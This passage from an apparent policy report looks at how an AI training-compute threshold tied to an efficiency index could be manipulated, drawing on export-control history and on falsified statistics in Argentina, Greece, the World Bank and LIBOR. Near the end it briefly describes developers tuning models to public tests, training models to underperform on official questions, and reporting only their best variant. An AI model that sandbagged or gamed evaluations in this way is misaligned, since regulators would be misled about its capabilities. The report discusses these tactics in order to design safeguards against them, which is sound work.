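Congress added its own checks in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which became law in November 1997. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

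The president could raise this notification level but had to send Congress a report first. The report had to cover whether foreign countries already supplied computers between the old and new levels, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect US security. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) describes a wait of about 180 days after the report before the new level took effect. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000. The president also had to wait 120 days before moving a country out of Tier 3. Congress did not have to approve either kind of change, so the delays mainly gave it time to pass a law blocking the change.

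The 180-day wait was too long for the pace of change. The notification level rose to 6,500 MTOPS on 23 January 2000, and nine days later President Clinton announced an increase to 12,500. He announced a further increase to 28,000 before the 12,500 level took effect on 14 August, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). The Bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) then set out an increase to 85,000 before the 28,000 level had taken effect.

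A 180-day wait would cause the same error in a compute threshold as any other six-month lag. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, a 60-day wait would leave the threshold only about 1.2 times too high, which seems tolerable if somebody uses the time to examine the evidence.

### Who supplied the evidence

For the 1996 reform, the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a Stanford University study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). It estimated which computers the government could no longer control and compared them with the machines that important national security applications needed. A useful limit has to lie between those two performance levels. If it is too low, buyers can get the computers elsewhere, and if it is too high, exporters can sell machines that matter to an adversary's military. The government's own figures of 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS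 in 1996 followed the same reasoning.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined the decision in *Export Controls* (1998). GAO called the Stanford study a key element in the reform but found that the study lacked enough evidence to support its conclusions about availability and did not assess how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes. In testimony the same year, GAO reported that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to obey US controls. American manufacturers told GAO that they had lost no sales to foreign competitors in Tier 3 countries, which weakened the argument that the old limits were giving business to foreign companies.

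In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) repeated the exercise, asking whether the original case for controls still held and where a limit could now be set. According to a Georgia Tech listing, this second study formed much of the basis for the 1999 changes.

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 relied much more on industry. In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies and trade associations, wrote to Commerce asking for a higher limit. In December the president's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten companies as producers.

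GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) tested this prediction by contacting the companies. As of May 2002, only Unisys was making such a server. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one. A market research firm told GAO that nobody had shipped one in the first quarter. Commerce had not done a formal study of foreign availability. Its officials said this was because industry had made its case informally, and senior officials also told GAO that the department lacked the resources for such studies.

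The coalition's co-chairs included Unisys's director of government affairs. An official who relied on the coalition's forecast should at least have called the ten manufacturers. The Unisys connection does not show that anyone meant to mislead Commerce, and companies often misjudge how soon a product will sell.

GAO was equally critical of the security analysis. The report to Congress suggested that powerful computers would be of little value to countries without experience in using them, but did not discuss China and Russia, which had that experience. A 2001 Energy Department study had found that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO that the new limit was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, rather than on the computers' military uses.

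In reply, the Commerce Department admitted that the servers might not have reached the market as quickly as expected, but argued that buyers could get the same power by combining cheap computers. The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but still thought controls on high-performance computers no longer worked. GAO responded by citing an October 2001 Defense Department study that found clusters inferior to single machines from American suppliers.

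GAO was right that the president's report did not support the increase, but the agencies were also right that a limit from the mid-1990s could not last. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that most new desktop computers in 2004 ranged from 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have exceeded the 1996 limit for China. This was a good reason to raise the limit, but it did not establish how high the new one should be.

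GAO also published its findings too late, in August 2002, five months after the increase took effect. It had worked on the review from February to July. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) had already found that the previous increase was inadequately justified, and GAO (2006) found that the report supporting the switch to APP did not fully address the three legal requirements either. An outside review of an efficiency index would be more useful if the reviewers saw the calculation before the new threshold took effect, or if the law suspended a change that failed the review.

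### Clusters and new chips

Under the 1994 formula, exporters did not add together the ratings of computers connected by an ordinary local network. A specially designed machine with thirty-two 100-MTOPS processors scored 2,425 MTOPS, above the supercomputer threshold of 1,500. Thirty-two separate 100-MTOPS computers stayed far below the threshold, even if the buyer networked them to run one large program.

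In the 1990s, faster networks and better software made such clusters much more useful. Clusters were harder to run than a single large machine and did not match one on every problem, but they made it increasingly pointless to control computers individually. GAO had concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective for this reason.

By then, few people defended MTOPS. The first Stanford study had concluded in 1995 that technological change had made it a poor basis for controls, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. In 2000 and 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended dropping it. Yet the government kept using it until 2006. Commerce told GAO in 2002 that the fiscal 1998 act required MTOPS, so the department could not choose another measure on its own.

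Officials also disagreed about what should replace MTOPS. In 2002 the State Department argued that an adjusted count of floating-point operations would have the same problems, favour some manufacturers and be unacceptable to other governments. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on such a measure, APP.

The changeover required a link between the old and new series, and an efficiency index will need one too when its reference method becomes obsolete. For some of the lesser limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security found a chip whose CTP was close to the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. A limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of an Intel 386 from the 1980s, became 0.00001 WT. The bureau set the main limit of 0.75 WT through a fresh assessment. It admitted that a computer performance level of 500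 MTOPS in its procedural rules had been "repeatedly overlooked" while it raised the main limit. A law that uses an adjustable threshold should therefore define it once and refer to that definition everywhere else.

The AI chip controls had a similar problem within a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced limits that applied only to chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600, so Chinese companies could buy it without an American licence.

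The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data transfer condition and added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area. The density test prevents a manufacturer from avoiding the TPP limit by selling several small, powerful chips instead of one large one. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP just under 2,400, where another of the limits began. The H20 also had very fast memory, which makes a chip useful for running finished AI models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the chip's memory and data transfer speeds. In July the government said it would grant the licences.

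Nvidia did nothing improper by designing chips to comply with the rules, but each redesign showed that the government had controlled only some of the features that made a chip valuable. AI developers could respond similarly to an efficiency index by moving their improvements into stages of development that the index does not count.

### A threshold that followed open models

In January 2025, in the final days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It would have returned to country groups, with few restrictions on close allies, caps on how much AI computing power most other countries could import, and continued denial of exports to countries such as China. It also extended export controls to the weights of AI models, the parameters a developer needs to run or copy them.

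The limit for models was 10^26 FLOP, and it did not apply to open-weight models. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. Controlling them would have achieved little, because a foreign buyer could download a better one for free. The effective limit would therefore have risen as open models improved, without a new rule.

If regulators judged power by training compute, the release of an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would exempt a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If they judged power by performance, a very efficient open model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP could exempt the same closed model. Choosing between those readings involves the same disputes over tests and compute estimates as an efficiency index. A foreign company could also have loosened an American export control by releasing a powerful enough open model.

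This moving reference was never tried. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Commerce said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. These objections concerned the whole framework, so they are little evidence of whether a threshold linked to open models would have worked.

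The chip controls outlasted the diffusion rule, and TPP and performance density still determine which AI chips need a licence. But the licensing policy has loosened. In January 2026 the bureau said it would consider sales to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal as before, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the exporter met other conditions. The new range includes Nvidia's H200, whose TPP of about 15,800 is more than three times the main limit from 2022.

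### Relieving companies is easier than regulating them

Most of the changes to the export thresholds raised the limit and freed exporters from a duty. An efficiency index would usually lower a threshold and impose duties on more developers, so the speed of the increases between 1999 and 2002 may be a poor guide to how quickly a government could make such a change. Newly covered AI developers would have good reason to fight it, including in court, whereas computer manufacturers had no reason to oppose rules that let them sell more machines.

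The incentives to provide evidence would also differ. Computer companies benefited from showing that powerful machines were widely available, so they voluntarily gave Commerce their forecasts. AI developers that want to avoid new duties would benefit from keeping quiet. Commerce could have called the ten manufacturers to get the information it needed, but a custodian could not learn how efficient AI developers' methods were just by calling them.

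## How official and benchmark figures have been manipulated

GAO showed that the Commerce Department had relied on a poor industry forecast, but not that anyone had lied. By contrast, Argentina and Greece reported false economic statistics, World Bank staff altered a ranking of countries, and banks misreported their borrowing costs to move an interest rate. When the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was dismissed in 2025, the political pressure was public, but nobody has found an altered figure. These five cases are only analogies for an AI efficiency index.

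### Argentina's consumer prices

Argentina's consumer price index determined how much the government owed on its inflation-linked bonds and affected the official poverty rate. It became a political problem in 2006, when annual inflation rose above 12 percent. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo 2013) reports that the government first tried subsidies and price controls. In January 2007 it took direct control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and dismissed the people who computed and published the index. Official inflation stayed below 9.7 percent that year, while expected inflation in surveys reached 30 percent.

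Cavallo, an economist then at MIT, checked the official figures against price data that the government could not alter. From October 2007 to March 2011, software recorded daily prices from supermarket websites in five Latin American countries. Cavallo combined them into an index for each country, using official weights where possible, and compared it with the official figures for the same kinds of goods. Annual inflation averaged 3.00 percent online and 3.19 percent in the official data in Chile, and 27.43 and 29.38 percent in Venezuela. The two measures also matched well on average in Brazil and Colombia. In Argentina, however, inflation averaged 20.14 percent online and 8.38 percent in the official data. Over the whole period, Argentina's online index more than doubled, while the official one rose 35 percent.

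Cavallo then checked whether the gap had an innocent explanation. Prices at a second Argentine supermarket and prices of goods under government price controls also rose much faster than the official index. A basket of 45 basic foods, matched to the one INDEC used to measure extreme poverty, rose 91 percent in online prices and 31 percent in official figures. Dividing the online inflation rate by three gave the closest match to the official series. Cavallo therefore suspects that someone changed the totals at the end of the calculation, where only a few people would see them, though the exact method is unknown. Cavallo's 2021 slides, *Real Time Inflation Measurement*, show that before the takeover the government also tried to identify the shops in the index's price sample.

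The government's motive for the manipulation is less certain. A bond principal of 100 pesos would have grown to 135 if indexed to the official series, and to more than 200 if indexed to these supermarket prices. Some economists think the government manipulated the figures to save that difference. Others note that a low inflation forecast let it avoid sharing extra tax revenue with the provinces. Cavallo thinks it more likely that the government was hiding what it took to be a temporary rise in inflation, and then found the lie harder to admit each year.

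The government also punished people who published other figures. In February 2011 it sent several economists letters that fined them heavily and threatened them with jail if they continued. Most stopped, and opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, began publishing an average of the private estimates instead.

In February 2013 the IMF censured Argentina for breaching its obligation to supply accurate data (IMF, 2013). This was its first such censure of a member and could have led to Argentina losing its voting rights, according to Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*. Argentina attacked the IMF but promised a new national price index the same day, according to MercoPress' *Argentina lashes back at the IMF but announces new CPI* (2013). That December the IMF gave it until the end of March 2014 to publish the index, with more steps due by February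 2015, according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina’s deadline to improve economic data extended by IMF*. The index was fixed for good only after a new government took office in December 2015 and rebuilt it. The IMF lifted the censure in November 2016, almost ten years after the takeover.

If efficiency tripled each year and a custodian reported a third of the true growth rate, as INDEC did with inflation, the official index would rise by 67 percent a year instead of 200. After two years, the index would have risen from 1 to 2.8 instead of 9, and a threshold that began at 10^26 FLOP would have fallen to 3.6 × 10^25 instead of 1.1 × 10^25. The false series would still speed up and slow down at the right times, as Argentina's did, so checking its shape would not expose it. Outsiders would also have much less to compare it with than Cavallo had when he exposed INDEC, because developers do not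 display their training compute as shops display their prices.

### Greece's deficit and Andreas Georgiou

EU rules limit member countries' annual budget deficits to 3 percent of GDP. A country that exceeds the limit can face a formal procedure and, if it uses the euro, fines. Greek governments therefore had a reason to report small deficits, and in 2004 Eurostat found that they had misreported the figures for years.

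The estimates for 2009 rose four times in about eighteen months.

| Date of estimate | Greek deficit for 2009, share of GDP | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 3.7% | Government forecast |
| October 2009 | 12.5% | Government forecast |
| Early 2010 | 12.7% | Government estimate |
| April 2010 | 13.6% | Result published by Eurostat |
| November 2010 | 15.4% | Revised result published by Eurostat |

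The first two figures come from the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) and the rest from the news agency MNI (2010). The jump from 3.7 to 12.5 percent is weaker evidence of falsification than it looks, because both numbers were forecasts for a year that had not ended. The Commission attributed the increase to the economic crisis, overspending before an election and accounting decisions. The change to the 2008 deficit, from 5.0 to 7.7 percent, is stronger evidence because that year was already over.

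The problems with Greece's figures began before statisticians did any calculations. The Commission found that Greek authorities had submitted incorrect data and broken accounting rules. Departments sometimes passed figures by telephone without keeping a written record. The statistics office was not independent of the finance ministry, which left the figures open to "political pressures and electoral cycles". Since 2004 Eurostat had made ten visits and published five formal reservations about Greek data, but it had no power to audit the accounts behind the data. Greece itself made the largest correction when it sent new figures on 21 October 2009, shortly after an election brought in a new government.

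Greece then created an independent statistical authority, ELSTAT, and the EU later gave Eurostat stronger powers. Andreas Georgiou, a statistician from the IMF, became head of ELSTAT in August 2010. In November he sent Eurostat the corrected figures, including the 15.4 percent deficit for 2009. Greek critics accused him of exaggerating the deficit, and prosecutors began investigating him in 2011.

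Courts repeatedly cleared Georgiou of inflating the deficit, for the third time in 2019, according to *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025). But in August 2017 an appeals court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for sending the figures to Eurostat without a vote by ELSTAT's board. The European Commission responded that it had "full confidence" in ELSTAT's data for 2010 to 2015, according to European Sources Online's *Former Greek Elstat chief sentenced over deficit figures*. In a separate case that year, a court found Georgiou liable for "simple slander", which can consist of true statements that damage someone's reputation (Amstat News, 2023).

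The European Court of Human Rights ruled in March 2023 that Georgiou's trial over the vote had been unfair, and he asked the Greek courts to reopen it, according to Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case* (2023). The Greek Supreme Court agreed to reopen the trial in 2025. The International Statistical Institute welcomed the decision and argued that Georgiou had followed the European statistical code when he declined to hold a vote (ISI, 2025). In September 2026, almost sixteen years after Georgiou sent the figures, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had annulled his conviction.

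### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

From 2003 the World Bank's annual *Doing Business* reports ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. A country's rank had few automatic consequences, although an American aid agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, used some of the underlying data to decide which countries could receive its grants. Governments cared about the rank because investors saw it, and India made reaching the top 50 a national goal.

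Before the World Bank published the 2018 edition of its Doing Business report in October 2017, draft results showed China falling from 78th place to 85th. The Bank's leaders were asking member countries for more capital at the time, and China was its third-largest shareholder. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank's board later hired to investigate, concluded that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed the team to improve China's position. It also concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and an adviser had applied pressure.

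Staff first looked for a change of method that would raise China's ranking, such as adding data from Hong Kong. They then revised China's answers on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China finished 78th, the same rank as the year before.

Staff also made improper changes to the data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. When the Bank corrected the data, Saudi Arabia moved from 62nd to 63rd and the Emirates stayed 16th. Azerbaijan rose from 34th to 28th, so the changes had lowered its rank.

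Employees reported the problems internally in June 2020, and the Bank suspended the ranking that August. It published WilmerHale's findings in September 2021 and ended *Doing Business* the same day. Georgieva, who by then led the IMF, denied wrongdoing. The IMF's board decided the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and she kept her job. The dispute over who was responsible does not change the Bank's own finding that staff had altered the data.

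The Bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024. It publishes its detailed data and scores topics separately instead of giving one overall rank. An efficiency index could not drop its overall figure, because a legal threshold needs a single number. It could avoid another weakness of *Doing Business*, where senior managers saw a draft result early enough to seek changes that would improve it. If leaders of an AI institute learned that a draft index of 3.1 would bring a favoured company under the law and 2.9 would not, they might ask staff to re-examine whichever model had raised the figure.

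### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. It set the interest on at least $300 trillion of loans, derivatives and other contracts. Every working day, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it thought it could borrow. With a panel of sixteen, the administrator discarded the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the rest.

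This trimming offered limited protection, because a single false answer could still move the average. Suppose the sixteen answers run from 3.01 to 3.16 percent in steps of 0.01. The middle eight average 3.085. If the bank that should have answered 3.12 says 3.00, the administrator discards its answer, but 3.04 moves into the middle group and the average falls to 3.075. On a $10 billion contract covering three months, that difference of a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000.

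Traders at several banks asked colleagues to submit higher or lower borrowing rates to benefit their trading positions, and sometimes coordinated with other banks. During the financial crisis, banks had a second reason to understate their rates, because a high borrowing rate made a bank look weak. At Barclays, senior managers told staff to keep the submissions low.

In 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* compared the banks' answers with the price of insuring their debts against default and found several that looked too low. Regulators then obtained emails and chat messages in which traders made their requests openly. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay American and British authorities about £290 million, and other banks later paid much more.

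Misconduct in setting Libor was harder to judge because banks had to estimate the interest rate at which they could borrow, even if they had borrowed nothing, so more than one answer might be honest. A British court convicted the trader Tom Hayes in 2015, but the UK Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2025 because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that a submission influenced by trading interests could not be genuine, when that was for the jury to decide. The Supreme Court added that there had been ample evidence on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted him.

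Britain made false LIBOR submissions a specific crime and moved the benchmark to a new administrator under official supervision, but regulators concluded that better policing was not enough. Andrew Bailey, then head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, said in 2017 that about a dozen banks were submitting one of the LIBOR rates daily even though they had made only fifteen relevant transactions in all of 2016. The main dollar LIBOR rates ended in June 2023. Their replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), is based on actual overnight loans backed by US government debt. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it as the median interest rate on these loans, weighted by loan size. The loans total more than $1 trillion a day, so one false report would barely change the rate.

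SOFR differs slightly from LIBOR because it leaves out most of the risk that a bank will fail. To convert old contracts based on three-month dollar LIBOR, the industry added about 0.26 percentage points to SOFR, the median gap between the two rates over five years. A custodian would have to make a similar conversion if it replaced developers' estimates with a new measure.

LIBOR is the closest of these cases to an efficiency index built from figures that developers report, because the companies supplying the data had a financial interest in the result. Suppose five developers report gains of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the custodian uses the median, which is 4. If the developer with a gain of 5 reports 2.5 instead, the median drops to 3 and the threshold rises from 2.5 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

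The custodian can make lying riskier by asking for facts that a company has already recorded, such as the number of chips in a training run and how long they operated. Asking how much compute an older method would have needed resembles the LIBOR question, because the answer is hypothetical. The custodian cannot fully adopt the SOFR solution, however, because frontier training runs are about as rare as the interbank loans that Bailey described, and no large market produces independent evidence of their efficiency.

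### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the country's main employment and inflation figures. Social Security benefits adjust automatically based on its consumer price data. The monthly employment count has fewer direct legal effects, but it influences interest rates and the public's view of the president.

On 1 August 2025 BLS reported that the economy had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its figures for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000, according to the release quoted in Calculated Risk's *July Employment Report* (2025). Together the revisions lowered the count by 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her of manipulating the report.

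BLS publishes a first estimate before every employer in its survey has answered, then revises it as more replies arrive. The May revision was unusually large. The Journalist's Resource calculated that it removed 86 percent of the original gain, and found no earlier cut of more than half to a positive figure since 2007. Bloomberg's *Biggest Job Revisions Since 2020 Expose Pitfall of Economic Data* (2025) pointed to seasonal adjustment and low response rates. Large revisions are a fair reason to ask whether the survey needs improvement, but they are poor evidence of fraud, because someone who wanted to mislead the public would have little reason to correct the numbers so publicly.

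Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the agency, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at BLS since 2015, as commissioner by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, Reuters, 2026) found that Trump had offered no evidence against McEntarfer and that there was no evidence of manipulation afterwards either.

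BLS has also continued to publish bad news. Hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, it announced the largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. In December it reported a loss of 6,000 jobs in November and lowered its figures for the previous two months by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). These reports are hard to reconcile with a campaign to make the economy look better, though they don't prove that every figure is right.

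No legal reform followed the dismissal. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods and that BLS would announce each change in advance, with the supporting research. The promise is useful, but a later commissioner could drop it.

The agency has also become weaker in ways unrelated to false figures. Mutikani reports that the administration disbanded outside advisory boards before the dismissal, and that more than a third of senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. BLS has cut the sample for its consumer price index and stopped calculating about 350 producer price indexes. It could not collect the data for October's unemployment rate during a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, so it did not publish the monthly rate for the first time in its history. Mutikani notes that both parties had underfunded BLS for years, so anger over the jobs report cannot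 be the only explanation for the cuts.

### Points of attack in an efficiency index

People who wanted a different number intervened at several stages. Some of the damage at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) happened without anyone trying to change a figure. An efficiency index would be similarly vulnerable at each stage.

| Point of attack | What happened elsewhere | Matching step in an efficiency index |
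|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Argentina removed its price statisticians, and Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner | Choosing who computes and certifies the index |
| Method changes | World Bank staff looked for other ways to calculate China's rank | Choosing the tests, the reference method and the sample of models |
| Input data | Banks submitted false rates, and Greek authorities submitted incorrect accounts | Collecting and checking training records |
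| Release timing | BLS released some price and employment data at improper times in 2024 | Publishing the index and changing the threshold |
| Funding | BLS reduced its price sample | Paying for staff, audits and test runs |
| Later punishment | Greece prosecuted Georgiou, and Argentina fined private economists | Protecting officials who sign the index and outsiders who publish rival estimates |

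Appointments matter more for an AI index than for a price index because its methods are much less settled. Argentina's new managers had to depart from the evidence to report 8 percent inflation when shop prices were rising by 20 percent. The head of an AI index could choose 16× a year instead of 60× without falsifying anything, and could cite Scher for either rate. A hostile government might therefore only need to appoint a qualified expert who sincerely preferred the method that suited it. Outsiders could criticise the choice but would struggle to show that it was dishonest.

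A change of method can be expensive even when it is public. Argentina had issued securities that paid out if its economy grew fast enough. It changed the base year of its GDP series and then decided that growth in 2013 had been too low for a payment. In 2023 the High Court in London ruled that Argentina had wrongly converted the contract's targets to the new series and owed investors about €1.3 billion. A custodian that links an old reference method to a new one could likewise change a threshold, by mistake or on purpose. The law should therefore specify the conversion before anyone knows how it will affect the result.

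In 2024, failures at the BLS gave some people market-moving data before others, according to a government inspector's report covered in *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (Revell, 2026). Early knowledge of an efficiency index could help a developer avoid regulation. If the law applied the threshold in force when a training run began, a developer that heard the threshold was about to be lowered could start its next run a few days early and stay outside the law. An official could also help the developer without leaking anything, by delaying publication until the run had started.

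Funding cuts and delays would usually leave the threshold too high. If progress is threefold a year, a 43-day shutdown would leave it about 14 percent too high. The custodian could recover most of the missing information afterwards if developers had to keep their records, whereas BLS could not ask households in December whether they had been working in October. A permanent cut to test runs would do more harm, because the custodian would have to rely on whatever developers told it.

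Prosecution after the fact is the hardest of these threats to guard against, because a later government or private complainants can bring it. Georgiou was convicted of failing to hold a vote, and the law could have stated clearly in advance whether he needed one. A statute for an efficiency index should name the person who certifies each value, state whether a board must approve it, and protect the certifier from liability for an honest estimate. It should give outside researchers similar protection. Argentina's government could silence private economists with fines, and the researchers best placed to challenge an official efficiency index may depend on developers for model access or on the government for grants.

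## Publishing methods, outside review and revisions

Legal protection does little for outside researchers who cannot see how the custodian calculated the index. They could not check an efficiency index against public data, the way Cavallo checked Argentina's official price index, so the custodian would have to publish more about its calculation than a price statistician does. It would also have to let someone check the parts it could not publish.

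### What the custodian should publish

| What to publish | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|
| Definitions of performance, training compute and the base date | Tell whether two values measure the same thing |
| The code, with a record of each version | Re-run the calculation and look for mistakes |
| The list of models, with a source and range for each compute figure | Spot missing models and doubtful figures |
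| Every exclusion, with the reason | See whether leaving out a model changed the result |
| The margin of error, and results from rejected methods | Judge how much depends on the custodian's choices |
| A release calendar, fixed a year ahead | Notice a delay |
| A log of method changes, with the index before and after each | Separate algorithmic progress from changes in the calculation |

Scher found that excluding two models cut one estimate from 60× to 44× a year. The custodian could recalculate the index without each model in turn and publish the results. If removing one model lowered the index from 3.0 to 2.4, readers would know how much the threshold depended on that model.

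The custodian should word the margin of error carefully so that readers know what it covers. An index of 3.0 with a range of 2.2 to 4.1 implies a threshold between 2.4 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but a range like this usually covers only the uncertainty within one method. The disagreements over scale and reference methods are larger, so the custodian should also publish the results that the methods it rejected would have given.

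### Rules for statistics and rules for benchmarks

Two existing sets of rules cover most of that table. The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), which the UN Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994, lists ten short principles for government statistical agencies. Agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds and explain their sources and procedures, and they may object when people misuse their figures.

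The second set comes from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of financial regulators. Its *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013), written in response to the LIBOR scandal, makes 19 recommendations for organisations that run financial benchmarks. The recommendations don't cover indices that national authorities produce for public policy, such as consumer price indices, so a government custodian would be following them voluntarily.

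Under IOSCO's rules, a published method should explain which data take priority, how staff use expert judgement, what happens when data are missing, and when an error leads to a revision. Each new value should come with a short account of how much judgement went into it. Before an important change of method, the administrator should give its reasons, allow time for comments and publish a summary of its replies. It should appoint an independent auditor and keep its records for five years, including the name of everyone who worked on each value.

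The UN principles contain no rules on audits, errors or revisions, which they leave to national laws and codes. Neither set expressly requires publication of source code or a release calendar, so a statute for an efficiency index would have to add both requirements.

The UN and IOSCO principles differ most sharply over company data. Under the UN principles, an agency must keep individual returns strictly confidential and use them only for statistics. IOSCO also expects confidentiality, but wants administrators to give regulators relevant documents on request. That makes sense when a regulator is investigating manipulation of the benchmark, but with an efficiency index it would break the promise that no return will be used for enforcement.

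The better combination applies the UN rule to training records and IOSCO's rules to almost everything else. The law would need a narrow exception to let prosecutors use a return as evidence that it was false. The index would have to drop IOSCO's requirement that a benchmark rest on an active market, because frontier training runs have no such market.

### Keeping tests and records secret

Full openness would expose training records and tell developers which tests count. Companies already have commercial reasons to tune models to well-known tests. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new school maths problems to match a popular public set. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, although the leading models did about equally well on both. Such tuning would make methods look more efficient than they are and push the threshold too low. A developer that wanted a higher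 threshold could instead train its model to perform badly on the official questions.

Keeping the test questions secret makes both tricks harder. But if the custodian runs its test on a company's own servers, the company can read the questions in its logs, unless the law lets the custodian have the logging switched off, as the EU's rules do for the Commission.

Developers can also inflate their scores by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Before Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, chance alone would put the best score about two standard deviations above the average. The custodian should therefore require developers to name one version of each model in advance, and score only that version.

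If the questions are secret, outsiders also can't find the bad ones. One remedy is to retire and publish a quarter of the questions every three months, so that each becomes public within a year. The remaining questions would link the old test to the new one. The custodian would also have to keep working copies of the base-date models to run new questions on them.

Delaying publication gives company records some protection. The US Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its interest rate meetings after about five years, when historians can use them to judge the decisions but they can no longer move markets. Details of a training method also lose value as competitors overtake it. But a mistake found two years later has already affected two years of regulation, and records of where training data came from could remain sensitive for as long as someone can sue over the data.

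Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. The US Census Bureau built a synthetic version of a confidential database of American businesses. Researchers wrote their programs on the artificial records, and the bureau could run the programs on the real ones. This works well with millions of businesses, but with five developers, artificial records that preserved the most efficient training run would identify the company behind it, and records that blurred it would produce the wrong index. Outsiders could still use synthetic data to check that the code follows the published method.

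Only people who see the real records can confirm the value itself. The most practical arrangement is for two outside teams, sworn to secrecy, to recompute the index separately before the custodian certifies it. The custodian could publish both results without publishing the inputs. If it calculated 3.0 and the teams got 2.9 and 2.4, the public would learn of a serious disagreement, and the custodian would have to explain it before anybody's duties changed. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, so their names and past work for developers should be public.

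### A commission on consumer prices

Recomputing an index shows whether the custodian followed its method, but not whether the method is sound. In 1995 the US Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin, to examine the consumer price index (CPI). The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) concluded that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Among other faults, the index did not properly account for improvements in product quality or for shoppers switching to cheaper products.

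The finding mattered because the CPI determined increases in Social Security benefits and tax brackets. The commission cited an estimate that the bias would add $148 billion to the federal deficit in 2006. The American Prospect (2001) argued that the new consensus owed more to political convenience than to new research, since a lower CPI would cut the deficit through a technical change that "left few political fingerprints".

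This objection has some merit, because the politicians who commissioned the review were also trying to reduce the deficit. But much of the evidence came from BLS. Greenlees explains in *The BLS Response to the Boskin Commission Report* that the commission had no research budget and relied on work by BLS and others for many of its estimates. Greenlees ran the CPI programme at the time and so had a reputation to defend, but BLS had published research on these biases before the commission existed.

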